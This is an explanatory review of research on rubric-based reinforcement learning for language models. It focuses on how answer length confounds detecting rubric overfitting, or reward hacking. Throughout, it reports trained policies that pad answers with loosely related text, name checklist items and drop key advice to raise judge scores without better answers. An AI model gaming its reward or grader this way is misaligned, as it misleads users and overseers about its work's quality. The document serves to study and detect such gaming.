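# Answer length and verbosity as confounds in detecting rubric overfitting

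## What is rubric overfitting, and why does answer length make it hard to detect?

Rubric overfitting occurs when training raises a language model's score on a written grading checklist without improving its answers. It arises in open-ended work such as medical advice or research planning. In mathematics and programming, developers can train a model by reinforcement learning (letting it try, scoring the attempt, and adjusting it toward what scored well) with an answer key or software tests to score each attempt. An open-ended question, such as one about a sick child, has no answer key, so developers attach a rubric to it, which is a list of written criteria, usually weighted. A second language model, the judge, checks every answer against the rubric, and the resulting score is the reward that training tries to raise.

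Much of the research literature calls rubric overfitting "reward hacking." Detecting it requires checking whether the answers improved, and answer length affects all the usual ways of checking. Rubric training tends to lengthen answers, sometimes to several times their original length, so any change in quality nearly always comes with a change in length.

### From answer to score

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question from a public set of medical training prompts: at what age do children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the joint? Its rubric has 16 criteria. The table shows five of them, shortened, with weights and two answers invented for illustration. The short answer is one sentence stating that most cases occur between ages 1 and 4, with a peak at 2 to 3. The long answer gives the same range and adds the wider age span, the decline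 after age 5, the loose ligament that explains the age pattern, and how a doctor puts the elbow back.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that most cases occur between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | met | met |
| Gives the wider at-risk span, about 6 months to 5 or 6 years | 3 | not met | met |
| Notes that cases are rarer after 5 and very rare after 7 | 3 | not met | met |
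| Links the risk to loose ligaments and a growing skeleton | 2 | not met | met |
| Leaves out unrelated treatment and diagnosis | 2 | met | not met |
| **Score** | 15 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 13/15 = 0.87 |

The arithmetic in the last row is the standard rubric reward, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set it out. For an answer graded on $n$ criteria,

$$\text{reward}=\frac{w_1 v_1+w_2 v_2+\cdots+w_n v_n}{w_1+w_2+\cdots+w_n}$$

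where $w_1$ is the weight of the first criterion, $v_1$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion met and 0 if not, and so on down the list. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between questions whose rubrics differ in size. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls (worded positively, as in "avoids misinformation") 0.9. They also tried handing the judge the whole list and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10, which did somewhat better in their tests, but the weighted sum remains the usual choice.

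During training, the policy (the model being trained) writes a batch of answers to each question, 16 in Gunjal and colleagues' runs, and the judge scores each answer using the formula. An algorithm, usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each score with the batch average and adjusts the policy to make above-average answers more likely. If the two elbow answers were in the same batch, the adjustment would favor the long one.

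Some rubric criteria have negative weights because they describe something an answer should not do, and researchers score these criteria differently. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add points for each fault the answer avoids. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts points for each fault committed and then clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. The difference is large enough to make comparisons across papers unreliable. Mahmoud and colleagues scored an untrained model both ways on HealthBench, a public benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 0.212 when faults lost points and 0.474 when avoiding them earned points.

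### What counts as overfitting

Rubric overfitting here means that a model's score on the training rubric rises without a matching improvement in its answers. This differs from textbook overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that has overfitted to a rubric can score well on new questions too, because it has learned a habit of writing that the judge scores highly. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge and tested on 300 questions outside the training set, that judge's scores kept rising while those of stronger judges leveled off. Detecting the problem therefore requires some change in the grading as well as held-out questions.

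Mahmoud and colleagues separate two sources of score gains that don't reflect better answers. In one, the judge misapplies the rubric. For example, it might pass the ligament criterion above because the answer mentions ligaments, even though the answer never links them to the child's age. The researchers sorted 53,447 of these wrongful credits by cause: the answer met only part of a compound criterion (36%), the judge inferred content that the answer never stated (35%), or the judge matched the answer to the criterion too loosely (29%).

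In the other case, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits part of what makes an answer good. Under the elbow rubric, for example, a long answer that has already lost two points for bringing up treatment loses no more points for a dangerous mistake about that treatment. A stronger judge would apply the criteria more accurately but wouldn't supply the missing ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the points, because in a weighted sum an answer that misses the one decision that matters can earn the points back with easy items, even if every criterion is sound.

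### How researchers test for it, and where length gets in

One test is to regrade the same answers against the same rubric with a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with a panel of three leading models from different companies. Their medical training runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, as the judge. When the panel checked the criteria the policy had gained credit for since the last checkpoint, it unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar split on HealthBench, where training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. Part of the gap came from judges crediting content that was entirely absent from the answer.

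Answer length can still affect a comparison between two judges, even when both grade the same text. Yang and colleagues graded a medical policy every 20 training steps with its training judge and with a stronger one. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. They argue that a constant bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down without changing its shape, but concede that errors that change along with the policy could change the shape. Steadily lengthening answers might cause such errors if the stronger judge becomes harsher on long texts or worse at following them.

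In the science runs, every late answer from the standard policy hit the generation limit, so the judges were probably grading unfinished text. This may explain some of the 22-point fall in the stronger judge's score, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which a policy gaming a checklist would be expected to write.

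Researchers can also change the criteria, scoring the answers on a held-out rubric that training never used to see whether the gains carry over. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and had the same judge grade its HealthBench answers on two sets of criteria. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed items specific to each conversation, much like those used in training. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which mostly concerned whether the answer got the main decision right for the user. The judge was a model, but its agreement with physicians' labels (0.62) was close to the average physician's (0.65).

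In this test, the effect of answer length depends on how the held-out criteria are worded. One user in the benchmark wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which warns against an emergency referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. Long answers score lower on criteria of that kind, but they would score higher on criteria that list further facts to include. The choice of held-out criteria therefore biases the result somewhat for or against long answers.

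In the remaining test, experts or models compare two anonymous answers without a rubric and say which is better. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing research plans that a model wrote before and after rubric training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals. Mahmoud and colleagues got the opposite result in medicine, even with a strong training judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the base model (the model before rubric training) on 78.4%.

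Blinding hides which model wrote an answer, and showing each pair in both orders cancels any preference for whichever comes first, but neither hides length. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, the trained model's answers averaged 5,778 characters and the base model's 2,086, a difference any reader would notice. How readers judge the extra length depends on their taste and instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges rate conciseness separately before giving an overall score, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* told its judges to take unnecessary length into account, so the verdicts for the base model partly reflect what the judges were asked to consider.

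Judge models can disagree even when they are given identical instructions. On the same pairs of science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge model chose the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of the decided cases and another chose it in 90.3%. The first treated the trained model's more complete answers as worth the extra length, and the second did not.

### Confounder or mediator

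Suppose a blind judge prefers the long elbow answer. If the extra text merely looks thorough, length is a confounder, a factor that affects the measurement and is mistaken for the thing being measured. But the parent may have a six-year-old and need the sentence about the decline after age 5, which takes extra words to include. Length is then a mediator, a step through which training produced the better answer, and correcting for length would remove part of a real improvement. Verbosity is length that gives the reader nothing they need. The paragraph on resetting the joint is verbosity, at least for this question, but the sentence about older children is useful to this parent even though it makes the answer longer.

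Statisticians usually reserve the word "confounder" for a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Answer length comes after training and cannot cause it, so by that definition length is always a mediator, and the dispute is over whether the part of training's effect that passes through length should count. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses both terms. It calls length an "undesirable mediator" and estimates what a judge's preference would be if both answers were equally long. "Undesirable" is fair if length matters only because judges prefer longer answers. With rubric training, however, some of the effect may come from longer answers including facts that were previously missing.

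Adjusting for a mediator can also exaggerate an effect, or even reverse its sign, when the path through the mediator works in the opposite direction to all the other paths. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show this in *Not always towards the null*, using simulated data on education and breast cancer. In their simulation, more education raises a woman's risk by 2 percentage points overall. Education also reduces smoking, which lowers the risk. An analyst who adjusts for smoking blocks that protective path and reports a rise of 13 points.

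Rubric training could make a model include more useful facts, which lengthen its answers, and also make it more careless. Adjusting for length would then remove much of the credit for those facts and leave mostly the effect of the carelessness, so the trained model would look worse than it is. But if judges simply prefer longer answers, the same adjustment reveals a decline that length had been hiding. The adjusted score isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

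### Which length, and in what units

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If the judge sees only the final answer, only that answer's length can affect the verdict, and a count of all the generated text combines it with the length of the reasoning. Goel and colleagues let their policy reason at any length but set a strict limit on the finished research plan and reduced the reward if the plan exceeded it. The plans their experts preferred therefore came from training that limited the length of the visible text. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* turned off its models' reasoning mode, so its figures describe only the answers.

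Answer lengths are also hard to compare because developers set limits in tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, but papers often report averages in characters. A token of ordinary English is about four characters, fewer in formulas and tables. Mahmoud and colleagues capped training answers at 2,000 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allowed 8,192 tokens and deducted reward only beyond 4,096, and its standard rubric-trained policy averaged 11,700 characters. The policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' study could not have written answers that long, so its shorter answers are not evidence of a weaker tendency to write long ones.

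## Why does a rubric pay for longer answers?

Each added sentence is another chance to meet a criterion and raise the rubric score. A sentence that meets none usually leaves the score unchanged, and lowers it only if it contains a fault that the rubric lists. Because the policy writes without access to the rubric, it can't determine which additions will count, so including more tends to improve its expected score.

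Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each and one penalty, also worth a point, for recommending an unnecessary test. A focused answer meets four criteria and avoids the penalty, so it scores 4/10, or 0.40. The model then pads this answer with several paragraphs of loosely related material. Say the padding has a 40% chance of meeting each of the six remaining criteria and a 30% chance of triggering the penalty. The expected score is now

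$$\frac{4+(6\times 0.4)-(1\times 0.3)}{10}=0.61$$

GRPO compares answers to the same question, so how often the padded answer outscores the focused one also matters. If the chances are independent, the padded answer scores higher in about 90% of cases and lower in less than 2% of cases.

These figures are invented, but the incentive to pad would remain even if they changed a lot. With the same 30% risk of a penalty, padding would raise the expected score as long as its chance of meeting each criterion were above 5%. At the original 40%, the penalty would have to be eight points to cancel the gain. A second round of similar padding would raise the expected score again, to 0.73, partly because an answer can incur the penalty only once. Little changes if the rubric gives a point for avoiding the fault instead of deducting one for committing it, since padding still raises the expected score from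 0.45 to 0.65.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, measured the effect of answer length using criteria that physicians wrote. They asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios, and scores rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 additional characters. An answer that commits any listed safety-critical error scores zero, but models seldom commit those errors. On scenarios built from laboratory reports, ten models incurred an average of 4.5% of the available penalty points and earned only 16% of the points for recommending next steps, so they had far more points to gain than to lose. Zhao and colleagues caution that the rarity of the listed errors does not show the answers are safe. They also note that asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so the increase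 cannot be attributed to length alone.

Extra text that meets no criterion adds no points. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 for six judge models. But two families of models, one writing about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, had nearly identical average scores (0.875 and 0.868). The second family apparently used more words to make the same points. Both averages were also near the top of the scale, so extra text could add little. Rubric-trained policies, by contrast, write thousands of characters and usually still have many criteria unmet.

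### What rubrics list and what they leave out

The invented rubric offered ten points for content and one for avoiding a fault, and real rubrics can be just as lopsided. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric criteria, covering 500 prompts, by what the judge has to check. The criteria came from RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with rubrics that language models generated. The researchers then classified HealthBench's physician-written rubrics the same way. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something.

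| What the criterion checks | Example | Share of weight, RubricHub | Share of weight, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Lists several things | Gives at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Makes a specific statement | Says why blood becomes diluted in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | Advises seeing a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 18.6% |
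| Has a certain style | Uses language a layperson can follow | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Is correct throughout | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Respects a constraint | Does not invent eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The remaining 1% or so fits neither group. HealthBench is more balanced, partly because its physicians wrote items with negative points, but its presence-based criteria still carry more than three times the weight of the other group.

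Some presence-based criteria, such as plain language, don't favor length because meeting them doesn't take more words. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts at eight points in training and found that longer answers earned more presence-based points (a correlation of 0.53). The correlation was strongest for disclaimers (0.42) and weakest for style (0.11). Absence-based points did not correlate with length, so longer answers did not lose points for faults that would offset their gains for content. The researchers do not claim to have shown a cause. Length and scores both rise during training, so they could correlate even if the extra text earned nothing.

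The imbalance is hard to avoid because required content is limited and mostly known in advance, while possible errors are not. Someone writing the rubric for nursemaid's elbow can list the usual age range, the reason for it and a few exceptions. To penalize specific errors, they would also have to foresee that an answer might give the wrong dose of a drug nobody expected it to mention, overstate a weak finding, or start discussing a related condition. A catch-all criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" avoids the need to predict errors, but the judge must then check every claim, and the answer loses the same number of points for one error as for ten.

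Models also lose most of their points by leaving things out. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes the training of a healthcare model, reports that the starting model's failures on HealthBench were mostly missing content, with few penalties. The developers first trained it on examples that supplied the missing points. Its score on a version of the benchmark for clinicians rose from 0.503 to 0.601, but they discarded the result because scores dropped by 0.252 on the questions where the model got worse.

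### How easy points make up for a missed decision

Because points are added up, an answer can also make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces the rubric for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, which has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing the urgent warning signs is worth 10 points. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, is worth 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain is worth 7. An answer that includes those two easy items but omits the warning signs therefore earns 15 points for these criteria, while one that lists only the warning signs earns 10.

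The study makes the general argument using the expected reward, which replaces each verdict in the standard formula with the probability that the policy meets that criterion. Raising any of these probabilities by ten percentage points raises the expected reward by a tenth of that criterion's share of the weight, no matter how hard the improvement was to achieve. A small model can't reliably do the clinical reasoning needed to decide whether a patient needs emergency care, but it can already write a reminder to drink fluids. If the two criteria have similar weights, adding the reminder is the easier way to raise the score.

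As the study acknowledges, this argument concerns the objective and does not prove what training will do. But GRPO probably strengthens the tendency. If no answer in a batch meets a difficult criterion, that criterion creates no difference between their scores, and the policy learns nothing from it. The gains in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run also fit the argument. The share of points the policy earned rose from 25.6% to 60.4% for safety disclaimers, from 21.1% to 33.7% for specific statements, and only from 36.2% to 39.1% for verified correctness.

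Giving critical criteria heavier weights would reduce the problem but not remove it. In the accident rubric, the warning signs would have to be worth more than the other 31 criteria combined, which total 223 points, to ensure that nothing could outweigh them. No rubric can have two criteria that each outweigh all the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which calls the gains in a weighted sum "mutually compensatory," instead sets the reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. This protects the essential criteria, but an answer that meets them still earns points for further content. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a related failure in which confidently wrong answers receive partial credit.

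Medical schools have had similar trouble with the checklists examiners use to grade students' consultations with simulated patients. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Ahmed Mahmoud, 2023) reviews the evidence. In a study by Hodges and colleagues, experienced physicians scored lower than trainees on checklists but higher when examiners rated broad areas of competence. Experts tend to skip steps they judge irrelevant, so they lose points on a checklist. McIlroy and colleagues found that students who expected a checklist asked many closed, fact-gathering questions. They scored better on the checklist and worse on the broad ratings.

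Ahmed Mahmoud's own data look more favorable to checklists. Among 71 final-year students in Riyadh, the two kinds of score had a correlation of 0.86. But the same examiner gave both scores, and the students were all at the same stage of training. A checklist that ranks such a group well may still mislead when some candidates have adapted to it, as a policy does over hundreds of training steps.

### What the reward pays for before any training

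*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the incentive directly. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate what rubric-trained policies do, then recalculated the standard reward on a 100-point scale. Because no model was trained in the test, the changes in score reflect only the rubric and its judge.

Naming a concrete item from the checklist, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Mentioning only the general topic did not help (−0.4), so the reward at least depended on naming something specific. Adding an unwarranted high-risk test did not lower the reward (+0.3), because no criterion penalized it. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points, so the effects of the added test and the deletion are too small to distinguish from noise. An answer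 that dropped its key advice and named one more item would score about six points higher.

The small drop in score from deleting the advice should be interpreted with care, because several things could explain it. Medical rubrics in this study have around 30 criteria, so a single criterion is worth only about three points on average. The untrained answer may also have failed the relevant criterion already, or have given the same advice elsewhere. Whatever the explanation, the reward gave the policy almost no incentive to keep the advice.

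The researchers repeated part of the test on 300 training prompts in each of four domains, but also added correct, relevant material that no criterion required. They separately checked whether each answer included only helpful material and avoided repetition.

| Domain | Reward change from naming an item | Reward change from adding unrequested material | Change in share of answers passing the redundancy check after adding material |
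|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −25.0 points |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −33.6 points |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | −37.5 points |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −31.9 points |

Medicine is the only field where naming an item clearly raises the reward. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question and require work such as deriving a threshold energy, which a policy can't do by mentioning a term. In 195 of the 300 science cases, naming an item left the reward unchanged.

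Adding real material raises scores in all four domains, even though no criterion required it. The study doesn't fully explain why. The additions may have happened to meet some listed criteria, or the judge may have matched them to criteria too loosely. Either way, a longer answer can score higher without containing anything false or empty, and the downside shows up only in a check that the rubric doesn't include.

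The position of the added material made little difference to the reward. In 35 medical cases where the researchers could compare additions of similar size, the reward rose by 41.4 points when they put the material at the end and by 40.3 when they worked it into the answer. A policy can therefore gain these points without learning to organize its answers well.

### Coverage is recall without precision

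Search engine researchers measure results by recall, the share of the relevant documents that the search found, and precision, the share of the documents found that are relevant. A search that returns everything has perfect recall and very low precision. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) points out that a rubric score is a form of recall. It measures coverage, the weighted share of the wanted content that an answer includes, and largely ignores the rest of the answer.

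To measure the missing half, they split an answer into units of about one sentence and count the share that are both necessary and factually correct:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{units that are both necessary and correct}}{\text{all units}}$$

Suppose the focused answer from the first example has four correct sentences, each meeting a different one of the ten criteria. Its recall is 0.40 and its precision is 1. Padding adds twelve sentences, of which two meet new criteria and ten meet none. Recall rises to 0.60, while precision falls to 6/16, or about 0.38. A coverage reward depends only on recall, so the padding raises it. Precision divides by the total number of sentences, so a useless sentence lowers it even if nobody anticipated that sentence when writing the rubric.

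Ryu and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the standard reward. On medical test questions, recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7% and precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. In science, recall rose less, from 27.3% to 31.4%, and precision fell less, from 41.8% to 33.5%.

The precision figures depend on which sentences the grader, GPT-5.4, judged necessary. It was given the rubric, so it may have marked down useful sentences that the rubric's author had not thought of. More than half of the untrained model's sentences were also judged unnecessary. Still, the grader applied the same standard before and after training, and the drop in precision in medicine is large.

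Ryu and colleagues tried giving absence-based criteria more weight in medicine, but precision ended at 24.2%, slightly below the standard reward's 25.5%. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, brought precision only to 27.6%. The imbalance in weights therefore isn't the whole explanation. These changes likely did so little because the judge gives one verdict per criterion for the entire answer. Once a long answer has failed the necessity criterion, cutting or adding a few useless sentences doesn't change its score on that criterion. The researchers' own reward, FORK, combines recall with the sentence-by-sentence measure of precision.

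### Where breadth is worth paying for

For some questions, readers want high recall. Someone preparing a literature survey may ask for every method used to study a problem. Missing an obscure one could spoil the survey, while an extra entry takes only seconds to skip. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that the standard reward did slightly better than the paper's alternative on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions drawn from survey articles, because the alternative led the policy to summarize the main approaches and sometimes omit niche ones. For such questions, length is more likely to be a mediator than a confounder.

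More coverage did not guarantee a preferred answer. In Ryu and colleagues' science run, the standard reward raised recall on ResearchQA from 48.3% to 64.4%, but a judge without the rubric preferred the trained model's answers only 16.1% of the time. The judge's instructions included rating conciseness, which someone compiling a survey might care about much less.

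## How much do answers grow in rubric training, and does length earn the extra score?

Rubric training usually makes answers about 1.2 to 4 times as long, although in one medical project they shrank by almost half. Longer answers to the same question tend to meet more criteria and so score higher. But some policies reach about the same rubric score with far less growth, which suggests that much of the added text doesn't raise the score.

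### How much answers grow

Mahmoud and colleagues took the most detailed measurements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four separate runs, using either a weak or a strong judge on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. The other training settings were identical. They chose the judges by comparing candidates with a panel of three leading models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

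| Field | Training judge | Final length relative to the base model | Change in overall quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 4.1× | −2.26 |
| Medicine | Strong | 2.8× | −0.95 |
| Science | Weak | 2.4× | −1.65 |
| Science | Strong | 1.6× | −0.31 |

The quality ratings come from rubric-free judging. In both fields, answers grew more and lost more quality under the weak judge than under the strong one. A judge that accepts loose matches gives each extra sentence a better chance of earning credit, which may explain the growth. But growth alone doesn't predict the loss of quality, since science answers under the weak judge grew less than medical answers under the strong judge and still lost more quality.

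The 4.1× figure may also understate how much that policy's answers would have grown without the 2,000-token limit on training answers. If they started at around 2,100 characters, as in the main medical analysis, they ended at around 8,500, which is roughly 2,000 tokens.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows more clearly how answers can grow until they hit a length limit. It trained small Qwen3 models with a range of judges, using rubrics for legal, financial and medical questions. The average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900 in both, just under the 5,000-token limit. By the end, the limit cut off 35% to 96% of answers, depending on the run. Answers in these two fields grew with every judge, good or bad.

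Longer answers did not always score higher there. In the finance run where the limit cut off 96% of answers, the final score was 0.38, while most other finance runs reached about 0.45. The truncated answers may have scored lower because they lost their conclusions, but the runs also had different judges. According to the study, its length figures can't distinguish useful elaboration from verbosity.

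In one of its medical runs, answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens early in training to about one token 40 steps later. The policy had 1.7 billion parameters, and its judge agreed with stronger judges only about half the time. Verdicts that close to chance presumably gave the policy very little information about what to write. So reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen answers unless the reward encourages longer ones in some way.

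How much answers grow also depends on the starting model. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that ordinary rubric training lengthened the median answer by 133.7% for Qwen3.5-2B but by 18.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried a reward that treats the criteria like exam questions of varying difficulty and estimates the quality level that best explains which ones an answer met, instead of adding up points. With this reward, the median answer grew by 21.7% for Qwen and 5.0% for Llama.

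Training with the new reward kept the gains that ordinary training had made in the share of criteria met. Most of the length that the smaller model's answers gained under the ordinary reward therefore seems to have been unnecessary for the score. But Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once, and a repeat run might have produced different lengths.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, compares two ways of turning a judge's grading into a reward during one stage of training a medical model. In the first, the judge scored each criterion separately and the reward added up the results. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single grade. After 200 steps, answers were about twice as long with separate scoring as with a single grade. The report's scores imply averages of roughly 8,700 and 4,400 characters, respectively, on HealthBench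 Hard, a difficult subset of the medical benchmark.

The longer answers did cover more. During training, the policy with separate scoring met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% for the other policy. It also scored 56.2 against 50.5 on HealthBench Hard, which has its own physician-written rubrics, and 68.3 against 64.1 on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. Answers that were twice as long therefore gained about 17 points in coverage on the training rubrics but only 4 to 6 points in score on the benchmarks.

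The NAVER team suggests that a judge giving a single grade stops raising it once further details no longer change its overall assessment, while a summed score keeps rising with each additional rubric item the answer satisfies. This explanation fits the incentive described earlier. The team chose the single grade for its final model because adjusting for length reversed the ranking.

### What happened to the answers' quality

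Mahmoud and colleagues looked most closely at the medical policy trained with the strong judge. On 500 questions, its average answer nearly tripled in length. Without seeing the rubric, the panel compared its answers with the base model's and rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where the same policy's answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

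| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness, the quality closest to what the rubric measures, improved on the original questions. Conciseness fell by far the most. All three judges rated the trained model lower overall, with drops ranging from 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.39 for Gemini 3 Pro.

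The choices between answers show the same split. As described earlier, judges with the rubric usually preferred the trained model, and judges without it usually preferred the base model. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the judges favored the trained model when they had the rubric and the base model when they didn't, while the reverse happened on just 8. Random error alone would produce about equal numbers of disagreements in each direction.

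The result is much weaker on HealthBench. Among the 718 questions that had a majority winner both with and without the rubric, judges preferred the trained model on 68% when they had the rubric and the base model on 57% when they didn't. The two methods agreed on 58.5% of questions, compared with 27.8% in the original test.

Smaller growth therefore went with smaller losses, as one would expect if length itself caused part of the decline. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because the questions also changed. The policy had trained on questions like those in the first test, whereas HealthBench consists of conversations, many of them with ordinary users. The policy may have applied its learned habits less fully to these unfamiliar prompts, which would make its answers both shorter and less damaged.

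### Do longer answers to the same question score higher?

Comparing the base model with the final policy gives only two points per question. To trace the relation between length and score, Mahmoud and colleagues collected answers to the 500 questions at eight checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), 4,000 answers in all. They then compared each answer with the other answers to the same question.

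The method is to subtract the question's mean. For question $i$ and checkpoint $t$,

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t}=x_{i,t}-\bar{x}_i$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is the length of the answer and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average length of all eight answers to that question. If those answers average 4,000 characters, an answer of 5,000 characters counts as +1,000. The researchers did the same for coverage and then calculated the correlation between the two sets of differences. A question that needs a long answer no longer affects the result merely because its answers are always long.

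This is the source of the correlations with length mentioned earlier, of +0.525 for presence-based criteria and −0.005 for absence-based ones. Squaring the first figure shows that length statistically accounts for about 28% of the variation in presence-based coverage within questions. That link is substantial, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Subtracting the mean matters even more in the analysis of false claims. Hard questions tend to produce both low coverage and many errors, so pooling all the answers can make higher coverage appear to go with fewer false claims, even when false claims increase with coverage on each question. The following invented example has one easy question and one hard one, with answers from three checkpoints.

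| Question | Checkpoint | Coverage | False claims | Coverage minus question's mean | False claims minus question's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Early | 50% | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| Easy | Middle | 60% | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Easy | Late | 70% | 1 | +10 | 0 |
| Hard | Early | 20% | 4 | −10 | −1 |
| Hard | Middle | 30% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | Late | 40% | 6 | +10 | +1 |

Across all six rows, coverage and false claims have a correlation of −0.68, because the hard question has low coverage and most of the false claims. After subtraction, the correlation is +0.75, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Only the second correlation describes how answers to the same question change during training.

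In the real data, the pooled analysis found no correlation or a negative one. Within questions, presence-based coverage had a correlation of +0.20 with the number of false claims, +0.44 with the total number of claims, and −0.01 with the error rate, the share of claims that were false. The extra errors thus seem to come mostly from making more claims at about the same error rate.

This affects how to read the drop in factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00. The judges' scale counted false claims, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate would get a lower rating. The drop therefore isn't good evidence that training made the model's individual sentences less accurate, though the extra errors still matter to a patient who might act on any one of them. On HealthBench, presence-based coverage correlated more weakly with the number of claims (+0.17 for all claims and +0.07 for false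 ones), and again showed almost no relation to the error rate.

Subtracting each question's mean removes whatever stays constant about that question, such as its difficulty, but not changes that affect all questions. Length and coverage could therefore still correlate just because both rise during training.

One remedy would be to subtract each checkpoint's average as well. The analysis would then test whether answers that grew more than others at the same checkpoint also gained more coverage. In the invented table, coverage rises by ten points at each step on both questions, so this second subtraction would leave no variation in coverage. The real data may retain some variation, but the published correlations include the shared trend.

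The near-zero correlation between length and absence-based points (−0.005) doesn't settle whether length earns the extra score either. The share of absence-based points that the policy earned barely changed during training, from 51.6% to 49.6%, so it had little trend to share with length. The contrast with the correlation for presence-based points (+0.525) is consistent with added text earning those points, but it would also appear if length and content had risen for separate reasons.

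### An examination study that found no length premium

Jhen-Ke Lin, in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, argues that rubric judges don't reward length itself. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at low, medium and high reasoning effort, giving six answers per question. The same six configurations then served as judges and graded every answer three times using the exams' scoring guidance.

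Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher (median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74), yet the two models' average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 for Luna and 0.875 for Sonnet, even though Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters and Sonnet's about 520. Lin reads this as another case of Simpson's paradox. On any one question, the more complete answer is usually both longer and better. Between models, the extra length reflects a wordier style, which the judges don't reward.

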